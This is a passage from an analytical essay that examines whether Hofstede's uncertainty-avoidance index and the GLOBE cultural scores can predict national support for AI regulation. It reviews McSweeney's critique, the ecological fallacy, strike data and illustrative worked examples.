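| Hofstede's index and GLOBE values | 0.35 | about 61% |
| Hofstede's index and GLOBE practices | −0.62 | about 29% |
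| GLOBE practices and GLOBE values | −0.62 | about 29% |

A researcher who replaces Hofstede's index with GLOBE practices therefore reverses the order of about seven in ten country pairs, including Turkey and the United States. Hofstede's scores, in a table that AFS-USA reproduces, are 85 for Turkey and 46 for the United States. *Descriptive Statistics GLOBE Cultural Practices* gives 3.63 for Turkey and 4.15 for the United States. A researcher who expects more support for AI rules where uncertainty avoidance is higher would predict more support in Turkey using Hofstede's index, but more in the United States using GLOBE practices.

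The two indexes differ even more on Greece and Switzerland. Greece has Hofstede's highest score, 112, while Switzerland has 58. On GLOBE practices, German-speaking Switzerland ranks first and Greece is near the bottom, according to *Uncertainty Avoidance*. Russia, which has an estimated 95 on Hofstede's index, is last. GLOBE's *Germanic Europe* also lists Germany, Austria and the Netherlands as having especially high practices scores. If higher uncertainty avoidance predicts more support for AI rules, Greeks and Russians would be among the strongest supporters based on Hofstede's scores and among the weakest based on GLOBE's practices scores.

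Switching to GLOBE values does not remove the problem. Hofstede scores Canada higher than the United Kingdom (48 to 35), but *Descriptive Statistics of GLOBE Cultural Values* scores Canada lower than England (3.75 to 4.11), which again reverses the prediction. The GLOBE values score does at least measure what people want. One of its questions is whether society should have rules or laws to cover almost all situations or very few, which is much closer to a question about AI regulation than anything in Hofstede's index.

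Published studies have already conflicted in this way. The University of Queensland's business school describes one researcher who used Hofstede's scores and found the most uncertainty avoidance in the most corrupt countries. Another project used GLOBE and found the opposite, which could happen without a calculation error in either study.

### Hofstede's answer to GLOBE

Hofstede did not accept that GLOBE had measured uncertainty avoidance. He argued that its questions were too abstract and far from the respondents' daily lives. A manager at a local food company has little basis for saying how orderly his society is compared with others, whereas an IBM employee could easily say whether work made him tense.

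Hofstede then used the negative correlation between practices and values, which had also puzzled the GLOBE team, to support his case. He argued that managers who were asked to describe their society criticised it instead. People who want clear instructions notice when instructions are missing, so they rate their society low on practices and high on values. On this account, a low practices score reflects a strong wish for order, and the −0.62 correlation with his own index is expected.

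He also distinguished what people desire for themselves from what they consider desirable for everyone. He wrote that GLOBE's "should" questions measure the desirable, while IBM's questions mostly measured the desired. This matters for AI polls because asking whether the government ought to regulate AI also measures the desirable.

Hofstede ran a factor analysis on GLOBE's 18 scores for 56 countries to show that his dimensions were still present in its data. Five factors accounted for 76% of the variation. GLOBE's two uncertainty-avoidance scores were at opposite ends of one factor. That factor correlated at 0.75 with national income per head and, among Hofstede's dimensions, most strongly with power distance. Another factor, about whether institutions should put collective interests first, correlated with only one of his dimensions, the uncertainty-avoidance index, and only at −0.38. He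 conceded that most of the links between the two studies were not strong.

The argument about criticism is plausible for some respondents, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because a correlation can't test the theory if either sign can support it. For power distance, Hofstede treated a positive correlation of 0.57 with GLOBE practices as agreement between the studies. For uncertainty avoidance, he interpreted a negative correlation of similar size as agreement too.

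A simpler possible explanation is that the managers just described what they saw, which was order in Switzerland and upheaval in mid-1990s Russia. The link with national income fits this, since rich countries tend to have more dependable institutions. The GLOBE practices scores would then measure how orderly a society is, while Hofstede's index, which he says fundamentally expresses anxiety, would partly measure the strain of living without that order. Both scores could be meaningful, but a researcher could not use one in place of the other.

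### Whether countries keep their order

Taras and Steel cite evidence that national cultures change much faster than Hofstede thought. He expected his scores to last, and they quote his prediction that cultures would not change substantially "until at least 2100". Surveys of Americans every four years from 1992 found that authoritarian values declined steadily, then rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Taras and Steel's own analysis of 35 years of studies found a worldwide move towards individualism and lower power distance, especially in countries that had gone through dramatic economic or political change, such as China and the former Soviet republics.

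Such change matters for forecasting only if some countries move more than others. In *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?*, van Hoorn, Maseland and Beugelsdijk (2021) compared generations, reasoning that people born in different decades bring the values of different periods to the same survey. Recent generations scored higher on individualism and indulgence and lower on power distance, but the gaps between countries had changed little.

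The method can't fully separate generation from age, since older people may differ because they are old. It also provides less evidence about uncertainty avoidance than about the other dimensions, which account for all the average shifts that van Hoorn and colleagues highlight. A study of birth cohorts in more than 100 countries by Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018) has the same limitation. *Cultures change. So what?* by Gert Jan Hofstede summarises that study's findings for the twentieth century as changes in individualism, power distance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

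Gerlach and Eriksson cite a meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues, which found that later studies matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, but that the match weakened over time. Cultures may have changed, or researchers may have used increasingly different questionnaires.

The original uncertainty-avoidance scores may also have been collected at an unusual time. Kruger and Roodt report Newman and Nollen's (1996) argument that the dimension is a product of the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the Cold War may have raised scores in Europe. If tension at work rose and fell with the threat of war, the countries nearest the front line would have had inflated scores that later became out of date. This would explain why the dimension is so hard to find again, though the Cold War cannot easily explain why Denmark scored 23 and West Germany 65.

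### What recurs, and how old the scores are

Of the three original questions, the one about rules is the most likely to reflect a lasting difference between countries. People in some countries approve of strict rules more than people in others, and Minkov found this pattern across continents. But he found it to be part of collectivism, which has its own, better-tested index.

The evidence that the index measures anxiety is mixed. Hofstede cites work with the personality researcher Robert McCrae in which uncertainty avoidance explained 31% of the differences between 33 countries in average neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood that was measured much later than the index. This fits his description of the index as a measure of anxiety, but it gives no reason to think that anxious countries also want more rules, and Minkov's larger survey found no association between the two. Minkov's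 finding that the index does not predict well-being also casts doubt on it as a measure of anxiety. Support for the index's component on intention to stay with an employer is no stronger, because the index failed to predict how much people value job security.

What has not recurred outside Europe is the combination, on which the case for a single index rested.

The scores also differ in age. In October 2023, The Culture Factor updated its figures for individualism and long-term orientation using the 56-country survey from 2015 and 2016. It did not update uncertainty avoidance, which Minkov had recommended dropping based on the same survey. A researcher who copies a country's scores from the site can therefore get an individualism figure from the 2010s and an uncertainty-avoidance figure from around 1970. The academic files on *Dimension data matrix* have a version date of December 2015 but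 contain the scores from Hofstede's 2010 book.

Wilczek and colleagues compare Denmark's original IBM score with opinions on AI collected at least 46 years after the IBM survey ended. An employee who answered that survey at 25 in 1970 turned 81 in 2026, and many of the adults now polled about AI were not yet born when that employee took part.

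## The dispute over whether the dimensions cause anything

Uncertainty avoidance might cause nothing even if every later survey had reproduced Hofstede's scores exactly. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney made the best-known case against a causal reading in *Hofstede's model of national cultural differences and their consequences*, published in the journal *Human Relations* in January 2002. Hofstede replied in the November issue, and the editors then declared the exchange closed.

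### Five assumptions

Most of McSweeney's article is about measurement. He asked what would have to be true for the answers of IBM employees to reveal national cultures, and he found five assumptions:

1. An employee's answers come from three separate cultures, those of the organisation, the occupation and the nation, which do not affect one another.
2. National culture is visible in any small part of a country, so a group of IBM employees can stand in for it.
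3. National culture is what makes the answers differ between countries.
4. Comparing answers to a questionnaire is enough to identify that culture.
5. The culture is the same in every situation within a country, so what people say about work also holds at home or in a polling station.

McSweeney writes the logic of three separate cultures as a subtraction:

(OrC + OcC + NC₁) − (OrC + OcC + NC₂) = NC₁ − NC₂

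Here OrC is IBM's organisational culture, OcC is the culture of one occupation, and NC₁ and NC₂ are the national cultures of two countries. Because Hofstede compared people in the same job at the same company, OrC and OcC cancel out, leaving only the difference between the national cultures.

They cancel only if IBM has the same culture everywhere and selling computers means the same thing everywhere. McSweeney doubted both, since large organisations usually contain several cultures, some of them at odds with management. The three parts also have to add up without interacting. If working for IBM affects people differently in different countries, each bracket gains an extra term, I₁ or I₂, and the result is

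(NC₁ − NC₂) + (I₁ − I₂)

The survey doesn't separate differences in how threatened people feel by the unknown from differences in their job conditions. Suppose IBM pays far better than other employers in one country, and the share of staff who expect to leave within five years is 20 percentage points lower as a result. That country's uncertainty-avoidance index rises by 20 points under Hofstede's formula, although its people may feel no more threatened by the unknown than people elsewhere.

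Some evidence supports Hofstede here. In the 1980s he and his colleagues compared 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands and found that they differed strongly in what he called practices but only weakly in values. If that is generally true, the differences between local IBM offices should hardly affect employees' values. But two of the three questions in the index, on nervousness and on plans to stay with the company, don't ask about values, and a local employer could easily influence the answers to both.

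McSweeney considered two views of national culture in asking whether IBM staff can represent a nation. If everyone in a country shares its culture, any group can represent it, but Hofstede's own respondents often disagreed with their compatriots. If national culture is only an average tendency, the average at IBM may differ from the country's. Hofstede's standard answer is that he measured only differences between countries, which avoids this problem if IBM employees everywhere differ from their compatriots by about the same amount.

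The causal claim depends most on the assumption that national culture produces the differences. Hofstede sorted the answers by nationality, found differences and attributed them to national culture. But wages, dismissal law, unemployment and the wording of the translated questionnaire also differ between countries, so his comparison shows that something about the countries matters but doesn't identify it as culture.

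A questionnaire can also identify only the dimensions its questions cover. The Chinese Value Survey, which used different questions, later found long-term orientation but not uncertainty avoidance. Everyone in the IBM survey answered as an employee, at work, about work, whereas people consider AI regulation as citizens. Someone who likes clear instructions from a manager may feel quite differently about instructions from a ministry.

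Hofstede complained that McSweeney examined the IBM data in great detail but ignored the validations, and that the same objections would invalidate every cross-cultural study based on surveys. The first complaint is partly fair, because the validations suggest that the scores reflect real differences between countries. But they do not show that those differences are cultural, since dismissal law or wealth could produce the same correlations.

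### The argument against a single national cause

None of this shows that national cultures have no effects, and McSweeney did not say that it did. In his critique of the measurement, he took no position on whether national cultures with causal effects exist. He concluded that Hofstede's method could not have found them. He then considered whether such cultures are plausible at all, and was doubtful. He objected most to what he called a "mono-causal link" between a national culture and what people in that nation do.

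Spain, Russia and Yugoslavia are among his examples. Spain held free elections in June 1977, 19 months after the dictator Francisco Franco died. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and Russia got a new political and economic system within a few years. Yugoslavia, one of Hofstede's original 40 countries, broke up in a series of wars in the 1990s. If national values last for centuries, they existed before and after these upheavals, so they can't explain by themselves why the upheavals happened when they did. An explanation has to include something that changed, such as a death, a debt crisis or a party split.

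A defender of Hofstede could reply that even if a stable culture does not explain when attitudes change, it can help explain why the same event affects countries differently. ChatGPT arrived in most countries at about the same time, and a lasting unease about the unknown could explain why one public reacted with more alarm than another. This hypothesis is reasonable, and McSweeney's examples do not refute it. But it makes culture one cause among several, and a researcher would have to measure the others before attributing the difference to culture.

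Hofstede denied ever claiming more than this. He wrote that the rigidity was "in the eye of the beholder". He said that culture is redundant in many practical cases, where economic, political or institutional factors explain more, and that people need the concept only when those explanations fail.

### "Dimensions do not exist"

At the start of a new course, Hofstede used to write in large letters that culture doesn't exist. He meant that culture, values and dimensions are constructs, which researchers define to organise what they observe. He compared them to forces in physics, which nobody sees but physicists infer from the way objects move. Likewise, people can observe only words and deeds, from which they infer the "mental programs" that Hofstede called values and culture.

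Constructs therefore have to be useful for explaining and predicting behaviour. They can't be true or false in the way that a claim about a mountain's height can. Hofstede wrote that researchers should be prepared to drop them, or replace them with something better, as soon as they stop being useful.

The comparison with physics makes this standard sound easier to meet than it is. Newton's force comes with an equation that predicts the motion of objects nobody has yet observed, and any error in it would have been obvious, whereas uncertainty avoidance has no equation linking it to opinion on a new subject. Minkov found that the index did not even predict how much people value job security, which by Hofstede's own standard counts heavily against keeping the index.

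Hofstede wrote that the validations of his dimensions, more than 400 by 2001, "do not imply assumptions about causality". Each one may reflect a cause, an effect, circular causation or a hidden third factor. He thought circular causation links national culture and national institutions, because people's values shape their laws and schools, which pass the values on to the next generation.

Any of these explanations could account for a correlation between the index and support for AI regulation. The invented examples below show why it matters which one is right.

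| What lies behind the correlation | Example | If people became less uneasy about the unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty avoidance is a cause | Unease about the unknown makes people want rules for AI | Support for AI rules falls |
| Uncertainty avoidance is an effect | Decades of strict regulation taught people to value rules, at work and for AI | Support stays the same |
| Circular causation | Unease leads to strict laws, and living under strict laws makes people less used to uncertainty | Support falls, but perhaps slowly, as the laws change |
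| A hidden third factor | Bad experiences with large companies make employees tense and citizens keen on regulation | Support stays the same |

Opinions about AI in 2019 cannot have influenced the answers that IBM employees gave around 1970, but attitudes and institutions that already existed in 1970 could have influenced both.

A hidden third factor can easily produce a correlation large enough to impress. If a factor z is the only thing that connects the index x with support for AI rules y, then

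r(x, y) = r(x, z) · r(y, z)

If both correlations on the right are 0.8, the index and support correlate at 0.64, although neither affects the other. In a study of ten countries, that just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, 0.63. A reader who took this result as evidence for a cultural cause would be wrong, even though the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers can try to adjust for third factors, but they have to think of the right ones, and ten countries provide too little data to adjust for more than one or two.

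### Does the reply fit what Hofstede wrote elsewhere?

In the 2001 edition of *Culture's Consequences*, Hofstede wrote that his dimensions "affect human thinking, feeling, and acting", as well as organisations and institutions, "in predictable ways". McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2016), in *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little*, treat this as his boldest claim. But in 2002 Hofstede said that dimensions don't exist and that the validations of them imply nothing about causality.

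The two views are compatible. A dimension could be shorthand for values that millions of people really have, in which case "the dimension affects institutions" means that those people affect institutions by acting on their values. Someone can also accept that a correlation does not prove causation while believing on other grounds that the causation is there, just as a doctor might believe a drug works because she understands its chemistry, even though its trials are poor.

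Hofstede had little other evidence for a causal claim. The external evidence he cited in his reply consisted of the validations, and if those don't establish causes, almost nothing supports the word "affect" in the 2001 sentence. The two statements are logically compatible, but the evidence supports only the cautious one. His demand that constructs must "explain" behaviour has the same weakness. It is compatible with the disclaimer if "explain" has its statistical sense, in which one variable explains part of another when the two correlate. But explaining behaviour ordinarily means saying what causes it, and Hofstede gave up that claim in the disclaimer.

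When replying to a critic, Hofstede described his dimensions as tools, but in books for a wider readership he went on describing them as things that affect people. McSweeney and colleagues quote a 2005 book by Hofstede and his son that calls national values "as hard as a country's geographic position or its weather". They also trace a sentence saying that one dimension "affects ways of handling industrial conflicts" through books of 1991, 2001, 2005 and 2010, the last two published after the reply. Researchers who cite Hofstede for a causal claim about AI can find sentences that support it, but he disowned that inference when challenged.

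McSweeney replied to Hofstede in the same issue of *Human Relations*. In *The Essentials of Scholarship* (2002), he showed that Hofstede draws conclusions about individuals from national scores, despite condemning the practice. Williamson (2002) was more conciliatory in *Forward from a critique of Hofstede*, also in that issue. He thought it would be a waste to discard models like Hofstede's before anyone had a better one. But he accepted several of McSweeney's warnings, including that nobody should treat individuals as wholly determined by their culture or mistake a score for the thing it roughly measures.

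That is sensible advice for someone who needs a rough guide to unfamiliar countries. It is less helpful for AI opinion, where researchers can often ask people directly, which is better than relying on a cultural score.

### From countries to persons

The inference McSweeney accused Hofstede of drawing is called the ecological fallacy. ("Ecological" is an old term for data about groups or areas.) The standard demonstration is from 1950, when the American sociologist W. S. Robinson compared immigration and illiteracy in United States census data. Among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. But among states the correlation was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

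Both figures were correct. Immigrants tended to settle in states where existing residents could read, and those residents largely determined the state averages. Anyone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were unusually literate, when they were actually less literate than other residents.

In *Fashion founded on a flaw*, McSweeney (2013) adds an example that does not need a mixed population. A hung jury is indecisive, in that it can't reach a verdict, because its individual members are very decisive.

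Hofstede agreed with the principle, writing with Minkov in 2011 that his dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models* extends the warning to organisations and other groups within a country.

Using a country's score to predict its average opinion avoids the ecological fallacy, because both figures describe countries. The fallacy arises when someone explains that high-scoring countries want AI regulation because people who feel threatened by the unknown want rules, since that is a claim about individuals. The cause might instead be a long tradition of state regulation in those countries, which leads everyone there, anxious or not, to expect the government to step in.

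### What 4% means

Nationality also explains very little of how individuals answer. McSweeney quotes Hofstede's 1980 book, which reported that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the variance in answers. Gerhart and Fang recalculated the share in 2005 and got roughly 2 to 4%. For individualism, the most studied dimension, a review by Oyserman and colleagues put it at 1.2%.

To see what 4.2% amounts to, set the total variance of an answer at 1. The variance between country averages is then 0.042 and the variance within countries 0.958, so the standard deviations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Take one country that is a standard deviation above the average country and another that is a standard deviation below it, and pick one person at random from each. If answers are roughly bell-shaped, the chance that the person from the higher country gives the higher answer is

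Φ(0.41 / (√2 × 0.98)) ≈ 0.62

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.41 is the gap between the two averages. So even with two clearly different countries, someone who guesses from nationality alone is right about 62% of the time, against 50% for a coin.

The 4.2% figure does not refute the country scores, though critics sometimes cite it against them. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average. With a 4.2% share and 600 respondents per country, about 96% of the variation between the observed averages would be real and only 4% would be sampling error. Insurers similarly make money from group differences that are useless for predicting which individuals will crash next week. The figure also understates how much nationality matters for individuals, because people misread questions and have bad days, so a single answer is a crude measure of their values.

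But the figure limits what we can infer about individuals from a country's average. Poland and Denmark are at opposite ends of the European ranking, yet we learn very little from this about what a particular Pole or Dane thinks.

### The charge of determinism

The ordinary ecological fallacy is to assume that individuals resemble their country's average. In a 2013 article, McSweeney argues that many users of Hofstede's scores make a more serious error by also assuming that national culture alone makes individuals that way. He calls this the "ecological mono-deterministic fallacy".

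McSweeney first points out that Hofstede and GLOBE collected questionnaire answers and did not observe behaviour. He argues that no analysis of their data can therefore reveal a link between values and behaviour, so researchers have to assume one. He then points to variation inside countries. Homicide rates, for example, differ greatly by place, class, sex and ethnic group within a supposedly single national culture.

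The argument about behaviour is weaker when applied to opinion polls, because support for AI regulation is itself an answer to a questionnaire. Values have a more direct link to opinions than to actions, but the link to opinions still needs evidence that country scores can't provide.

McSweeney also argues that some averages may predict, but averages are not causes, and treating them as causes mistakes a summary for a thing in the world. He is right, but this proves less than he wants, because the attitudes being averaged may still be causes. A neighbourhood's average income buys nothing itself, but it is a fair record of how much money the residents have to spend. Similarly, if many people in a country feel threatened by the unknown, their feelings could influence what they want from government, and the country's average would reflect that. People may also respond to what they think others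 around them expect, so a widely shared attitude could influence even those who don't share it. However, the index's three components make it doubtful that it measures such a feeling.

"Mono-deterministic" seems too strong for Hofstede himself, who said that other factors often explain more. McSweeney answers that mentioning other factors means little if they play no part in the theory. That criticism does apply to studies that correlate an outcome with a country score and mention wealth or law only in a closing paragraph.

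McSweeney suggests testing cultural explanations by replacing "culture" with a made-up word, such as "bagabanga", and seeing whether you understand any less. "Poles want AI regulation because of their bagabanga" is about as informative as the same sentence with "culture". An explanation that Poles want AI regulation because they expect companies to misuse their data would pass this test, since a researcher could measure that expectation in Poles and compare it with their opinions.

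### A test with strikes

In 2016 McSweeney and colleagues empirically tested one of Hofstede's generalisations about masculinity, a dimension he also linked to assertiveness. He wrote that people in masculine cultures, such as the United States, Britain and Ireland, feel that a good fight should settle industrial conflicts, while people in feminine cultures, such as the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark, prefer compromise and negotiation.

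McSweeney and colleagues measured conflict by the working days lost to labour disputes per 1,000 employees. They averaged the data from 1996 to 2005 over two five-year periods so that one big strike would matter less. If Hofstede was right, the countries should rank in the order of their masculinity scores, or at least the three masculine countries should rank above the three feminine ones.

| Country | Hofstede's label | Predicted rank | Days lost per year, 1996–2000 | Days lost per year, 2001–2005 |
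| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | Masculine | 1 | 91 | 30 |
| Great Britain | Masculine | 2 | 21 | 26 |
| United States | Masculine | 3 | 61 | 13 |
| Denmark | Feminine | 4 | 296 | 36 |
| Netherlands | Feminine | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Sweden | Feminine | 6 | 9 | 34 |

Denmark lost the most days in both periods. Only one of the 12 rankings was correct, that of the United States in the earlier period. The looser prediction, that all three masculine countries would rank highest, held in 1996 but in none of the next nine years.

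Counting exact ranks is a harsh way to score a forecast. A random order puts one country in its correct place on average, regardless of the number of countries, so one hit in two rankings is hardly worse than chance. A general strike in 1998 also greatly raised Denmark's average for the earlier period. Without Denmark, the three masculine countries lost more days in those years than Sweden and the Netherlands. That pattern would partly support Hofstede if it had continued, but from 2001 to 2005 Sweden lost more days than any of the three.

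The wider comparison is more damaging. McSweeney and colleagues added ten countries, choosing the most masculine and most feminine with comparable data, which gave them eight of each. In both periods, five of the eight countries with the most days lost were feminine. No country in the sample lost fewer days than Japan, which has the second-highest masculinity score in Hofstede's index. The published averages give a rank correlation between masculinity and days lost of about −0.31 for 1996 to 2000 and −0.12 for 2001 to 2005. Both have the opposite sign from the one Hofstede's claim predicts, though with 16 countries neither is distinguishable from zero.

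McSweeney and colleagues also used the same 16 countries to test Hofstede's claim that small power distances reduce the chance of disruptive conflict, and it failed too. According to the claim, Austria should have had the fewest disputes, but it had the fourth-highest number in the second period. Correlations by year and by economic sector were no more consistent, and neither were the results of combining the two dimensions.

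Strikes are an imperfect measure of a national preference for a "good fight". Unions that bargain for the whole economy strike rarely but on an enormous scale, and some countries' laws make striking difficult, so the preference could exist without showing up in days lost to strikes. All 16 countries are also fairly rich. McSweeney and colleagues say that their results leave open whether national culture influences industrial relations. They also did not test uncertainty avoidance, so their results are not direct evidence about AI.

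The failure is more telling than these limits suggest because Hofstede chose the example himself, whereas a critic who searches for something a theory can't predict will usually find it. He printed the example in four books over almost 20 years, although figures that contradicted it were available from national statistics offices. The strike data are a reason to ask about the countries left out when a researcher claims that uncertainty avoidance makes publics favour AI rules and cites a few countries that fit.

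Between the two periods, Denmark's annual average fell from 296 days to 36, and Austria's rose from 1 to 80. Their masculinity scores stayed the same, so the scores could not have predicted either change. McSweeney and colleagues attribute Austria's low figure in the first period largely to a long-standing "social partnership". They describe the causes of the later increase as complex, and include weaker welfare policy goals, which resulted partly from European Union fiscal obligations, and the election of a neo-liberal coalition government.

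### Forecasting without a cause

In 2002, Hofstede treated the uncertainty-avoidance index as a correlate of other things and made no claim about causes. On that reading, the index could still be useful for forecasting. McSweeney and colleagues accept this, writing that a regular association is enough for successful prediction.

A government could not use the index to work out how to change opinion. If unease about the unknown makes people want AI rules, explaining how AI systems work might reduce the demand for them. If distrust of companies causes both the high scores and the support for regulation, the same explanations might change nothing, while a few well-publicised fines could change opinion a lot. A country's score would be the same in both cases. Hofstede also thought that values are very hard to change deliberately, so even if uncertainty avoidance were the cause, a ministry could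 do little with that knowledge.

The forecast itself depends on circumstances staying roughly as they were. Imagine that polls in several countries fit the line

support = 40 + 0.3 × UAI

The line predicts 47% support for AI regulation in Denmark, which has an index of 23, and 66% in France, which has an index of 86. Suppose that distrust of technology companies produces this pattern, and that a scandal makes Danes as distrustful as the French. Danish support would rise to 66%, but the forecast would stay at 47% because Denmark's index would still be 23. Someone who measured distrust could correct the forecast when distrust rose, but anyone relying on the index would discover the 19-point error only from the next Danish poll.

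## What the theory predicts for AI rules

Hofstede's writings support at least two arguments that link a high uncertainty-avoidance score to opinion on AI rules, with different predictions. One is that people who feel threatened by ambiguity want rules because rules reduce it. The other is that people in high-scoring countries have little confidence in officials, so they may fear AI without believing that government rules would help.

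### A need for rules

The argument from ambiguity is that AI is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar things feel more threatening to people in high-scoring countries. A law that settles what AI companies may do and who is responsible for any damage makes the situation more predictable, so people who dislike unpredictability should want such a law.

Hofstede himself linked high uncertainty-avoidance scores to a desire for rules in general. In a short lecture, available as a Coconote transcript, he said that high-scoring societies need rules "even if they are impractical or even if they are never practiced", while low-scoring societies want fewer rules and accept that people may sometimes break even the necessary ones. He also said that high-scoring societies believe in formalisation and low-scoring ones in deregulation. In his essay on culture, he lists the number of laws and rules among the index's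 correlates. According to a summary of his work hosted by the University of North Carolina, high-scoring cultures use "strict laws and rules, safety and security measures" to minimise novel and surprising situations.

But according to Geert Hofstede's website, the dimension is not about rules. The two positions are compatible if rules are only one of the things that calm people down. Hofstede also mentions fixed habits and a belief in experts. Someone uneasy about AI could avoid using it, or accept an expert's reassurance, and never feel the need for a law. The prediction about AI rules is therefore weaker than it first appears.

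The correlation with the number of laws is also not direct evidence of what the public wants, since parliaments and courts make laws for many reasons. Britain, Ireland and the United States have fairly low scores and a common-law tradition, which leaves much of the law to judges, while France, Italy and Spain have high scores and a tradition of detailed legal codes. These traditions could explain some of the difference in the number of laws even if people in all six countries were equally comfortable with ambiguity.

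Even if high-scoring publics do want more rules, survey results depend on how the question is worded. If people in one country want eight rules for AI and already have eight, while people in another want five and have three, the first public wants more rules in total, but only the second will tell a pollster that the government should do more. Asking whether AI needs rules and asking whether it needs *more* rules could therefore give opposite correlations with the index.

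Hofstede's remark about rules that nobody practises suggests a sharper test. If the need for rules is emotional, people in high-scoring countries should support an AI law almost as much when told it would be hard to enforce. A researcher could check this with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. One feature would be how easily the law could be enforced, which should matter less to respondents in high-scoring countries than in low-scoring ones.

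### Germany and the United States

Eitle and Buxmann used the argument from ambiguity and the two countries' scores (65 for Germany, 46 for the United States) to explain why Germany has stricter data protection. Their paper is mainly about how companies adopt machine learning. Eitle's doctoral thesis, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in an Organizational Context* (2023), reprints it in full. The paper's evidence is telephone interviews with ten people in Germany and eleven in the United States between May and August 2019. Most were data or IT specialists at companies, so they don't represent either country's public.

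Three of the Germans mentioned strong privacy regulations, and seven of the Americans mentioned weak ones. One American said the United States was "a little bit behind Europe" in thinking that machine learning needs regulation.

The uncertainty-avoidance explanation is hard to test with only two countries, such as Germany and the United States, because a trait unrelated to regulation has a 1 in 2 chance of ranking them in the order the theory predicts. With five countries, the chance of matching the whole order is 1 in 120. A researcher who chose the direction of the effect after seeing the results could make any difference between two countries fit the theory.

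Several of the alternatives are in the paper itself. Germany and the United States are 57 points apart on long-term orientation (83 and 26) and 24 points apart on individualism (67 and 91), both wider gaps than the 19 points on uncertainty avoidance. A public that thinks further ahead might want to regulate a technology before it does harm, and a less individualist one might accept more limits on private business. Eitle and Buxmann use a 5-point gap in power distance to explain why top managers have more say over machine-learning projects in American companies. If a gap that small is enough, almost any difference between almost any two countries can be given a cultural explanation.

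Many factors outside Hofstede's model could also explain the difference between Germany and the United States. Germans have lived under two dictatorships that spied on them, and the United States is home to many of the companies that privacy law would restrict. The most obvious difference is that Germany belongs to the European Union. The interviewees discussed the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU privacy law that applies equally in Denmark and Sweden, which score 23 and 29 on Hofstede's index. One interviewee pointed out that California had something like the European regulation, but the index scores the United States only as a whole, so it cannot explain why one state has such a law and another doesn't.

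A later quantitative study, *Uncovering Cultural Differences in Organizational Readiness for Artificial Intelligence* (Zöll, Eitle and Hendriks, 2024), also compares only Germany and the United States, so it has the same weakness. The original paper describes its study as exploratory and recommends adding Asian and emerging countries. Wilczek and colleagues are less careful, describing the original paper as a comparison of "regulation agendas" that might indicate what the public wants, which is a lot to infer from 21 specialists.

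### Fear without confidence in officials

People in high-scoring countries might want protection from AI but not expect their governments to provide it. In their 2010 book *Cultures and Organizations*, Hofstede, his son Gert Jan and Minkov wrote that citizens of countries with weak uncertainty avoidance trust politicians, civil servants and the legal system, while citizens of countries with strong uncertainty avoidance view all three negatively. They also described citizens in the high-scoring countries as "incompetent" towards the authorities, by which they meant that these citizens think they can do little about official decisions.

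Other summaries of Hofstede's claims support the same conclusion. Andrews University's teaching notes list weak interest in politics and repressed citizen protest as traits of high-scoring countries. Hofstede said in his lecture that among wealthy countries, those with high scores tend to do worse on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption.

Low confidence in officials clearly works against support for government AI rules, but a sense of having little influence over officials may not. People who think officials are dishonest or inept have a reason to doubt that an AI law would work. Those who only think they can't influence officials may still be happy for them to take charge, especially if they also believe in experts, as Hofstede says people in high-scoring countries do.

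As an invented example, suppose that fear of AI rises with the index while confidence in officials falls, so that 40 + 0.5 × UAI percent of people feel threatened by AI, and 90 − 0.5 × UAI percent of those people think government rules would help. Suppose also that only people who hold both views support government rules.

| Country | UAI | Feel threatened by AI | Of these, think rules would help | Support government rules |
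| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 23 | 51.5% | 78.5% | 40% |
| Germany | 65 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 42% |
| Poland | 93 | 86.5% | 43.5% | 38% |

Fear is much more common in Poland than in Denmark, yet support for rules is about the same. Anyone who correlated the index with support alone would conclude that uncertainty avoidance made no difference, although in this example it strongly affects both views. This could explain why the ten-country study found no significant direct link.

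A lack of correlation could also have arisen because the index is irrelevant. If researchers can explain a positive correlation between the index and support by the need for rules, a negative one by distrust of officials, and the absence of one by a mixture of the two, then no result can count against the theory. To test it, they have to measure fear of AI and confidence in officials separately, and say in advance how large they expect each effect to be.

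The link between the index and distrust is uncertain. Wilczek and colleagues cite a 2019 study that, by their description, found that Americans lacked confidence in government institutions to deal with AI and preferred industry-led regulation. The United States has a fairly low score, so distrust does not require a high one. The link also depends on the institution. In regional survey data from 2008 and 2010, people in areas with higher uncertainty avoidance trusted political parties less but the police more. People in those areas might therefore support an AI regulator more if they see it as a technical inspectorate than if they see it as a tool of politicians.

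Research on finance suggests that the quality of government may determine whether the index is related to an outcome. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes a study in which high-scoring countries tended to have financial systems based on banks rather than markets, but the relationship faded where governments ruled without reliable checks and balances. By analogy, uncertainty avoidance might raise support for AI rules in countries with such checks and do little elsewhere, though the study was about financial systems, not public opinion.

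Neither argument settles how people would view industry self-regulation. A company's code of conduct also provides rules, but they are voluntary, so people still don't know whether the company will follow them. People who are bothered by ambiguity should therefore prefer a law. For people who distrust officials, the preference depends on whether they distrust AI companies even more, which Hofstede's index doesn't measure.

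### Avoiding uncertainty is not avoiding risk

Hofstede rejected the reading of a high score as a sign of caution, so a high score does not by itself imply that a public will support whatever makes AI safer. *Cultures and Organizations* distinguishes risk, which concerns a particular event that has some probability of happening, from uncertainty, which has no probability attached because people do not know what might happen. Once people can put a number on a danger, it may still frighten them, but they may also accept it as routine. The Culture Factor nevertheless calls Algeria, which scores 70, "risk-averse".

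Hofstede's favourite example was driving. In the Coconote transcript, he says that people in countries with high uncertainty-avoidance scores drive faster on motorways and that speed limits there tend to be higher. Faster traffic is more dangerous, but everyone knows what a crash is, so speed does not cause the unease that the index is supposed to measure.

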